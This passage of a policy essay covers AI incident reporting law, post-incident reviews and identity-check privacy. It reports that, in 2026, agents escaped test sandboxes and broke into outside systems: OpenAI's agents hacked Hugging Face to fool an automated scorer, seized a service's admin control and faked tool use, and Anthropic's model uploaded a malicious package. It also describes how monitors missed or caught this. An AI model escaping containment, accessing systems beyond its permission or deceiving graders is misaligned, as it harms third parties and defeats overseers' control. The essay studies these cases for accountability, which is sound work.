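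Companies also have little official help in deciding what to report. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but it consulted on a draft only from 26 September to 7 November that year, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Final guidance does not seem to have followed, and in mid-2026 Sidhu and colleagues still described the Commission's reporting templates as drafts.

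### The July 2026 breakout as a test of the laws

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. The models used a previously unknown flaw to escape, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

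Article 73 did not cover this incident. The article had not yet started to apply, and a model in a hacking test is not a system for credit, recruitment or any of the other high-risk uses.

The state laws arguably did not require a report either. Three of their four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
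- a catastrophic risk materialises, causing mass casualties or over a billion dollars in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. This is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

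Arnold and Llerena doubt that the incident met all these conditions. The models cheated on a test, but early public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking but had not planned for an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably fell outside the exception for tests. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, because a break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties. California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the research organisation GovAI.

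The faked tool use that outside reviewers later found makes deception easier to argue, although it doesn't establish that the models were trying to get around OpenAI's monitoring. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the state laws, that a company may need a full investigation to find out whether it has to report an incident. An authority can't order that investigation if it doesn't know about the incident.

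The incident may, however, have been reportable under EU law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was, but warn that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording gives their conclusion some support, because a break-in at a company could count as "serious harm to property", a much lower threshold than a billion dollars in damage. But the Act doesn't define how much damage to property is serious. If the models had taken personal data, the incident might also have breached EU law that protects fundamental rights. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, although this doesn't prove that it had to.

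OpenAI could also argue that the Act does not cover the test because it exempts research. Lawyers make this argument about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The exemption seems easier to defend for the unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that summer. It would be odd if a rule on dangerous models stopped applying during tests in which developers turn off the safeguards, but a court would have to interpret the exemption as written.

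### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect shortly after the July incident, and in October its AI Office sent formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies had provided voluntarily insufficient. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

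By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments and security in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This would be a separate breach from failing to report, so the Commission could fine OpenAI for it even though OpenAI notified the Commission of the Hugging Face break-in.

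Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. According to the article, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

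If OpenAI's models had reached the internet and stopped there, that would have been a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, and so does the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. The EU AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, define incidents by actual harm. California's law is mixed because its deception category can cover events that have harmed nobody.

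**Early warning.** Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law requires reports only after mass casualties or enormous losses, the government will learn little from them that it wouldn't already know. Near misses can reveal a danger earlier, especially if several companies have the same problem. Suppose one kind of sandbox failure has a 1 in 50 chance of causing harm, and five companies each see it four times. The chance that none of the 20 failures causes harm is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If companies report only harm, the authority will probably hear nothing, and each company may dismiss its four cases as oddities. The authority would know about all 20 if companies also reported near misses.

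Reporting near misses could be a burden because they may be very common. Schwab and colleagues note that the 19 unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests came from only ten evaluation runs. At that rate, a large provider that ran 1,000 tests a year would have 1,900 events to report. By comparison, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. If each of the 1,900 events needed a full report that took 40 hours, the work would occupy about 45 people for a year. Half-hour notices would take one person a little over half a year. The authority would also have to read the reports. The true rate of misbehaviour is probably lower, because the institute had turned off key safeguards.

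A frank report can give regulators and victims evidence against the company that wrote it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research group IAPS, warns that developers may be reluctant to disclose such information. Under voluntary reporting, companies that disclose details also attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

Reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that monitors its models closely will find more near misses than one that doesn't, and could look more dangerous as a result. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena note that if a company has to report only what it finds in its risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly.

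Better reporting rules can reduce most of these problems. The first report could be a short notice with the date, the model and what it did, followed by a full report only for serious events or when officials ask for one. Companies could report minor near misses in batches every few months, and the law could let them anonymise and combine these reports. This would keep engineers free to deal with an emergency.

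Confidentiality would help too, because a report on a sandbox escape could reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to repeat the escape. But a report has little value if only one office sees it. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for limiting how officials can share what they learn about companies' internal use of models, since the federal government is usually better placed to deal with national security threats. A reasonable rule would let officials share full reports with other authorities that can keep them secret, and publish the general lessons.

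A safe harbour protects companies that report incidents from some of the legal consequences. The Commission has already made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. IAPS would go further and protect companies from liability for taking part in the reporting scheme, and GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours before adopting them widely. The protection should be narrow. It could stop a regulator from using a prompt and honest report as the basis for a fine, but it should not stop Hugging Face from claiming compensation for its losses, because a company could then avoid paying for its carelessness by filing a report.

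Voluntary channels can bring in information that the law doesn't require companies to report. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unclear how they use the agreement in practice. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for timely notice to the right actors. But a company can leave its most embarrassing failures out of a voluntary scheme. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts.

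*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones, including reports from the public. Ordinary users can notice failures that companies miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Companies may find it especially hard to detect small harms spread over many people, such as slightly lower credit scores for one district. In aviation, confidential voluntary reports work alongside mandatory ones, though AI companies may not respond to the same incentives as pilots.

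On balance, it seems better to require companies to report some near misses, defined by simple facts that they can check on the first day. For example, a law could require a short notice whenever a model escapes a sandbox or gains unauthorised access to a real computer. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to report in July without first deciding whether its models had been deceptive or had raised catastrophic risk. This trigger would miss dangers that nobody has anticipated, so a regulator would need the power to add new triggers and drop those that no longer produce useful information. GovAI also recommends covering near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

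### What a report contains

Reports are easier to compare when companies answer the same questions. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's template with frameworks from the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Subject | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | How people used it, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted | Detailed technical documents on the system, its model and its data |
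| The cause | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause left for the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, such as overreliance, misuse or human error; faults in the data, model or system | Detailed categories of cause from the start |
| The harm | Type and severity, mainly for users | Type and severity for a wider range of groups, such as children, businesses and trade unions | Type and severity, plus how often it occurs and whether anyone can repair it |

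The Commission's open questions suit an early report because the provider may still know little about the cause. The software company could write that its scorer undervalued applicants from one district and that it suspected a change in the credit bureau's data. A regulator would struggle to compare thousands of such answers, though. The OECD's categories would let the regulator count how often changes in data caused discrimination, but a company choosing a category in the first few days might pick the wrong one. It would make sense to ask open questions first and require the categories in the final report.

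The Commission asks for an incident's start and end dates but doesn't formally define either. The bank's incident might end when the software company corrects the scorer, when the bank reviews the old refusals, or when it compensates the families. The people reporting may also know only the month in which a fault began. The form could let them mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

The template for high-risk systems would not suit the July incident, because an unreleased model might have no EU database number and the victim was not a user. The Commission has published a separate template for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Arnold and Llerena say the American state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They would also want to know how hard it was to escape the sandbox, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there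 had been earlier warnings. These answers would help distinguish a weak sandbox from an unusually capable or badly behaved model, which need different remedies.

### How rare these duties are elsewhere

Few other governments require AI companies to report incidents. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that influence how people use AI but host no frontier developer. The sample included the EU but not the United States or China. Ten jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. Two of these, France and Germany, are subject to the EU's rules, and the other eight had no duty at all.

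The researchers checked each duty for four elements: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. They found 27 provisions that required or recommended some kind of reporting, but only three specified both a deadline and a consequence. Two were the EU's, and the third was a Brazilian rule that requires courts to report problems with generative AI within 72 hours, so it binds public bodies and not the companies that build the models.

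In the sample, no provider outside the EU had a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents. South Korea came closest to the EU's approach. It had binding obligations for developers of general-purpose models above a threshold of computing power, but these did not include incident reporting. Its only reporting duty was in guidelines for the financial sector and applied to financial companies. India had five reporting provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but none applied to model providers.

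The study is a working paper that counts reporting rules rather than reports, so it can't show how many incidents go unreported. It does show how much most countries depend on disclosure elsewhere. If an American model harmed a hospital in Kenya, one of the countries in the sample, Kenyan law would not oblige the provider to tell the Kenyan authorities. They might hear about it only from the hospital, the press, or a European or American regulator willing to share its report.

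## What does a proper review after an incident require?

A company often has to report an incident before it knows the cause. The review that follows should preserve the evidence, rebuild the timeline, find the causes, test the explanation, correct the fault and publish the findings. Three reviews from 2026 show how hard these steps are for AI systems. OpenAI reviewed its models' July break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its own account of the OpenAI incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

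### Preserving the evidence

Stopping the harm can destroy evidence that a review needs. Suppose the hospital's portal has just crashed and Dana Ruiz's testing agent, T-07, is still running. Wiping the agent's machine would stop the agent but also erase files that show what it was doing. The security firm should instead cut off the agent's access, copy the machine and the logs, and only then start repairs. It should also record who made each copy and when, in case anyone later disputes where the evidence came from.

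OpenAI managed this only partly. When it took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July, it kept the service's storage. It later preserved files that the agents had left in an outside account. Hugging Face credentials among those files helped the two companies work out that they were probably investigating the same incident. But OpenAI's copy of the agents' messages to one another dates from 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the messages. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed them but can't rule it out.

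The model is also evidence, because reviewers may want to run it again. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. This was sensible containment, but it meant METR could not run the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI kept the weights, so a later investigator could still test the model.

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act protects this kind of evidence for systems that are high-risk by use. It requires the provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings. If the maker of the bank's loan scorer retrained it as soon as a newspaper exposed its bias, and kept no copy of the old version, nobody could rerun the refused applications on the model that rejected them.

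The rule requires the provider to inform the authorities but not to wait for their permission. A company could also argue that the rule doesn't cover an urgent repair, because it refers to investigations. It binds only the provider, although the deployer may hold much of the evidence. The safest course is for the company to save a full copy of the faulty version before changing anything, so it can fix the scorer quickly without losing the evidence.

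### Rebuilding the timeline

A useful timeline starts well before the harm and includes what people knew and decided. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the Hugging Face incident to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
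| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed with new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
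| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it told Hugging Face |

Two weeks passed between the June alert and the attack. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. When it published the report, it was still reviewing how it responds to such warnings.

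METR's account isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The public therefore has only OpenAI's own account of the most important decisions before the attack.

Within those dates, METR could check the record more closely. The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no time for each action, so METR estimated the action times and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. It also picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and used the results to estimate that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

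### Finding the causes

Ezell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cause for an incident. Cognitive errors, which are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out, lead most directly to the harm. System factors (in the agent's training or software) and contextual factors (in its task or surroundings) make those errors more likely. A reviewer who looks only at the error will therefore miss the causes that are easiest to fix.

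If Ruiz had told the coordinating agent, C-41, to scan gently and T-07 still crashed the portal, the review might find causes of all three kinds.

| Category | Possible finding | Evidence | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive error | T-07 assumed that the old server could handle a fast scan | Its written reasoning and the settings it chose | Make the agent check the server's age before it scans |
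| Contextual factor | The scanner's manual called fast mode safe, and the scanner allowed any speed | The manual as T-07 saw it, and the tool's permissions | The firm sets a speed limit that no agent can override |
| System factor | The software dropped the word "gently" when C-41 handed over the task | Inputs and outputs of the hand-over software | The software's maker repairs the hand-over |

The speed limit is probably the best immediate correction because it would work even if the reviewers had misunderstood why T-07 chose fast mode. The categories can overlap. Ezell and colleagues use them to suggest explanations to test, not to assign blame.

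OpenAI's explanation of the July incident fits the framework fairly well. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assigned goal. The test included impossible tasks by accident, and its creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. METR adds that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway.

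The framework has no obvious place for the on-call staff's decision to let the June test continue. It borrows from an aviation method that also examines supervision and the organisation as a whole. A review of an AI incident should probably examine both too, or it may explain the model's conduct thoroughly but overlook what the managers did.

### Testing the explanation

A plausible explanation of an incident's cause can be wrong, as Anthropic discovered. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, the company considered the incidents closer to operational failures. Its models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access, and their written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

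In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation that an honest mistake was the main cause, after testing it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Researchers reran the model from a point just before it committed to this plan and changed the evidence it saw. When the signs that the internet was real were stronger, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of runs, up from 11%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. If an honest mistake had been the main cause, the stronger signs should have made the attacks less common.

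Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that its conduct was reckless. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model wrote.

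These tests support the new explanation better than the old one, but they have weaknesses. In many of the reruns, another model simulated the responses of outside systems, and AI graders classified the results. The company also found no single root cause in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. The model then attacked simulated outside systems, which shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

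The security firm could test its explanation in the same way, by putting "gently" back into T-07's instructions and rerunning the scan many times against a copy of the portal. If T-07 chose fast mode just as often, the lost word was not the main cause.

### Correcting the fault and publishing the findings

Corrections also need testing. Anthropic paused its cyber tests, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation, and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts. It now asks outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access").

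When Anthropic ran its monitors on the old incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models still did so about 30% of the time.

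OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is reassuring for ordinary users, but less so for future capability tests, which companies deliberately run with safeguards off.

Publishing lets outsiders challenge the explanation. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check its reading of that incident. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR had to paraphrase others. Ezell and colleagues suggest partial public releases and regular reports to oversight bodies for material too sensitive to publish.

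### What the outside team could establish

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. By the third visit, the team had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It could then estimate that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had joined the attack.

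The team also revised the likely motive. According to early accounts, the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR found that they seemed to be trying more to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, so that they could fool it. This matters for prevention, because securing the answers wouldn't stop a model from attacking the scorer.

Three people could not read this much material. Reading 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each (a token is a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word) at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work, and many of the transcripts were much longer. The team therefore relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

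These AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make malicious conduct look innocent. METR noticed no deliberate lies but isn't confident it would have detected them. It would have been useful to have another company's model repeat part of the work as a check, though OpenAI might have objected to sharing raw transcripts with a competitor.

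The agents faked tool use in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of those examined. All the falsifications the team found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The team looked for subtler falsification and found none, but can't rule it out because it would be harder to detect.

OpenAI's report covers some of what METR left out. It states, for example, that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. But METR did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. Neither report shows whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

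### Is access on a company's terms independent?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could say whether the redactions had removed anything important, and it said they had not, except in places marked in the text. This helps readers judge how far to trust the conclusions, but they still can't see the redacted evidence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Readers of METR's findings about OpenAI therefore have to rely on the researchers' integrity, whereas an auditor would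 also be subject to legal rules. This doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

METR replies that early access is valuable and that companies are easily discouraged from granting it. OpenAI agreed to the investigation on 29 July, nine days after it linked its agents to the break-in and while its own inquiry was still under way. METR's team could therefore ask for more data and question nine researchers while events were fresh. METR says it knew its conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It says this concern affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

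That admission supports part of Gyges's case, because a reviewer who needs to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. But the prospect of outside review can also improve a company's own work. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some runs with internet access. The company discovered the fourth incident only while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

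The terms of access also vary between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The amount of evidence readers lose when a company has a right to redact may therefore differ greatly between reviews.

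Companies have since promised more outside review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-level access, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for eight weeks, a period both sides can extend. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes these agreements because they were voluntary, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

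Voluntary access is better than none, and in July no American law would have produced a comparable public account within six weeks. But a company with more to hide can refuse it. It can also leave the most awkward questions out of the review's scope, as happened with OpenAI's response to the June alert.

### What a statutory investigator could add

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, can investigate without being invited. Federal law lets its investigators enter the site, inspect wreckage and records, and demand documents and testimony by subpoena. After a serious aircraft accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage and recordings until the board takes custody of them. People may move wreckage before then only for reasons such as rescuing someone or protecting the public. The board decides which questions to investigate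 and publishes the findings itself.

With similar powers, an investigator of the July incident could have questioned OpenAI's on-call staff under oath about why the June test continued. The investigator could also have obtained records from May and ordered the company to preserve the unreleased model for testing. OpenAI could still have asked the investigator to protect trade secrets, but it would not have had the final say over the report.

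The NTSB can't fine an airline or order a repair, and regulators may reject its recommendations. Its investigations are separate from enforcement because people may speak more freely to an investigator who can't punish them. The law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue using other evidence.

The board also relies on manufacturers and airlines, which usually take part in the factual investigation because they know the aircraft best, but their lawyers and insurers are not allowed to represent them in it. An AI investigator would need similar help, since few outsiders understand a company's training systems. Compulsory powers needn't end the cooperation that METR values, because a company that knows the investigator can demand data later could still volunteer it early.

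An AI investigator would depend on a duty to report incidents such as a model's escape inside a laboratory, which may leave no trace that outsiders can see. The NTSB rarely has this problem, because a plane crash is hard to hide. The AI investigator would also need secure computers on which to rerun dangerous models, and engineers whom AI companies can pay much more. One practical solution would be to let it hire groups such as METR for particular cases, with the investigator, not the company, setting the scope and deciding what to redact.

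## How can these duties be squared with privacy?

Investigators want names and complete records kept for years, but the people in those records are safer if operators collect little and delete it soon. This conflict differs for identity documents, conversation logs, tamper-evident records and everyday monitoring, so each needs its own remedy.

### Stores of documents and faces

IDScan.net, a company in Louisiana, checks customers' IDs for gun shops, car-rental firms, banks and other businesses. From April to early September 2026, an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage. Krebs (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* that a criminal website was selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. Whittaker (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* that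 the company's preliminary estimate was that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people. Both figures could be right only if IDScan held an average of at least ten scans per person, and the company didn't explain its estimate.

The theft may also weaken other companies' checks. The sellers published the journalist Brian Krebs's licence as a free sample, along with infrared and ultraviolet images of its hidden security features. Experts warned that forgers could use such images as templates to fool automated scanners.

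IDScan kept every scan by default, and customers on its cheapest plan could not change this. Krebs also cites an industry review which found that 10 of 26 companies selling ID-scanning products published nothing about how long they keep the images.

Documents can also leak through a client's smaller contractors. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) disclosed that intruders may have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users of its chat platform. A customer-service firm had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. AI providers should let people appeal a failed identity check, but the appeals desk can easily end up storing another set of passport copies.

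It is hard to say how common such breaches are. Paganini (2026), in *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data*, reports 88 incidents since 2011, 41 of which exposed documents, selfies or biometric data. The count comes from Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, and it mixes very different events. One is a reported exposure of about a billion sensitive records linked to the verification company IDMerit, which denies that anyone compromised customer data, according to Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*. The count also can't show how likely any one store of identity data is to leak, because nobody knows how many exist.

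### What the exposed Persona code showed

Persona runs identity checks for OpenAI and Anthropic. On 16 February 2026, three researchers reported finding 53 megabytes of its source code at a public web address intended for government work. The files described 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for bad press in 14 categories, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026).

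Persona's director of security confirmed the exposure but said it involved only browser code, on a test system with no customer data (Harris, 2026, *Post-incident review*). The company took the system offline 24 minutes after its security team heard about the report. Its chief executive told Gioino that the 269 checks are options and that a client might not need them all.

The code shows what Persona can do, but not which checks it runs on a ChatGPT or Claude user. Online rumours tied the company to the US immigration agency ICE. One of the researchers wrote in *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026) that they had found no reference to ICE in the files, and Persona denies any relationship with the agency.

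The same researcher raised a question about an address called "openai-watchlistdb", which Persona's chief executive didn't answer in their first emails. Public certificate records show that the address had existed since November 2023, well over a year before OpenAI announced identity checks. The name suggests screening against something like a sanctions list, but it doesn't show whom the service screened or what it kept. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer these questions by publishing which checks they buy, which lists they use and when they delete the results. Anthropic is the data controller for its checks, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. Under EU law, that makes it responsible for how its contractor uses the data.

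The simplest protection is to delete each scan as soon as the check is over, but this doesn't stop thieves who copy images as they arrive, as Krebs concluded they did at IDScan. The company handles about 22 million scans a month. Deleting them after seven days would have left it holding only about 5 million at a time, but thieves copying new scans for five months could still have collected about 110 million. It would be safer if the AI provider and its contractor never received the document.

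### Credentials that prove a fact without a name

Anonymous credentials make this possible. David Chaum set out the idea in *Security Without Identification* (1985), and Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published an efficient scheme in 2001. Suppose Dana Ruiz, the analyst at the security firm, wants to show an AI provider that she is a certified penetration tester:

1. The body that certifies testers checks her documents once.
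2. It signs a list of facts about her, such as her name, her certification and its expiry date. The list also includes a secret number that only her device knows, which the body signs without seeing it.
3. Her device sends the AI provider a proof that it holds a validly signed list with a current certification. It doesn't send the list or the signature.
4. The provider checks the proof with the certifying body's public key. It learns that the user is a certified tester and nothing else.

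Step 3 relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. A simpler proof of this kind, by Claus Schnorr, lets a device prove that it knows a secret number x. The device has published y = 2ˣ, where all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. If x = 7, then y = 13, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13.

The device picks a random number r = 4 and sends t = 2⁴ = 16. The provider replies with a random challenge, c = 3. The device answers with s = r + cx = 4 + 21 = 25, which it reduces to 3 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here. The provider then checks that 2ˢ equals t × yᶜ. Both sides come to 8, so it accepts.

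The provider never sees x, because the random r disguises it. A cheat who doesn't know x can prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but not to two, since anyone with two answers for the same t could calculate x. With numbers this small, anyone could find x by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that trial and error is hopeless and the cheat's chance of guessing the challenge is negligible.

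A fully anonymous credential would let a banned attacker return unrecognized. Ruiz's device can prevent this by computing a pseudonym from its secret number and the provider's name. She would always have the same pseudonym at OpenAI and a different one at Anthropic. OpenAI could ban her without knowing her name, and the two companies couldn't match their records. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement, in which each person would get one credential to prove that they are human.

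McConvey (2026) points out in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for such credentials. Most digital driving licences offer a weaker protection called selective disclosure, which lets the holder show only some of the facts. The issuer's signature on them stays the same, so companies that compare signatures can tell that two visits came from one person. Issuers can reduce this problem by supplying a batch of single-use copies with different signatures.

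Even the stronger credentials leave some problems. The certifying body still holds Ruiz's documents and could lose them, although she now shows them to one organisation instead of many. She could lend her device to somebody else. The facts she proves may still identify her if she is the only certified tester at a small firm.

### Opening a sealed identity

If an anonymous tester attacks a hospital, the police will want to identify them. In *Identity Escrow* (1998), Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank proposed a system in which users stay anonymous unless a separate party, which has the means to identify them, does so. In a modern version, Ruiz's device encrypts her name with the public key of an escrow body and gives the result to the AI provider. The device also proves, without revealing the name, that it matches the one on her signed credential, so she can't submit a false one. Only the escrow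 body can decrypt the name, and it receives the encrypted copy only if a court orders the provider to hand it over.

A single escrow body could abuse its key or have it stolen, so it is better to divide the key among several bodies. Suppose the secret key is 7. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(z) = 7 + 3z. A court office receives the share f(1) = 10, a data-protection authority f(2) = 13 and a civil-liberties group f(3) = 16. Any two can work out the line and read off f(0) = 7. One share alone is consistent with every possible key. In practice, each keyholder can do part of the decryption, so the complete key never has to exist in one place.

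The keyholders need rules about when to cooperate. The rules could allow them to reveal a person's identity only for a specified serious crime, and require them to record each disclosure in a tamper-evident log and tell the person once the investigation allows it. The provider could still suspend the pseudonym within minutes, since it doesn't need a name to do so.

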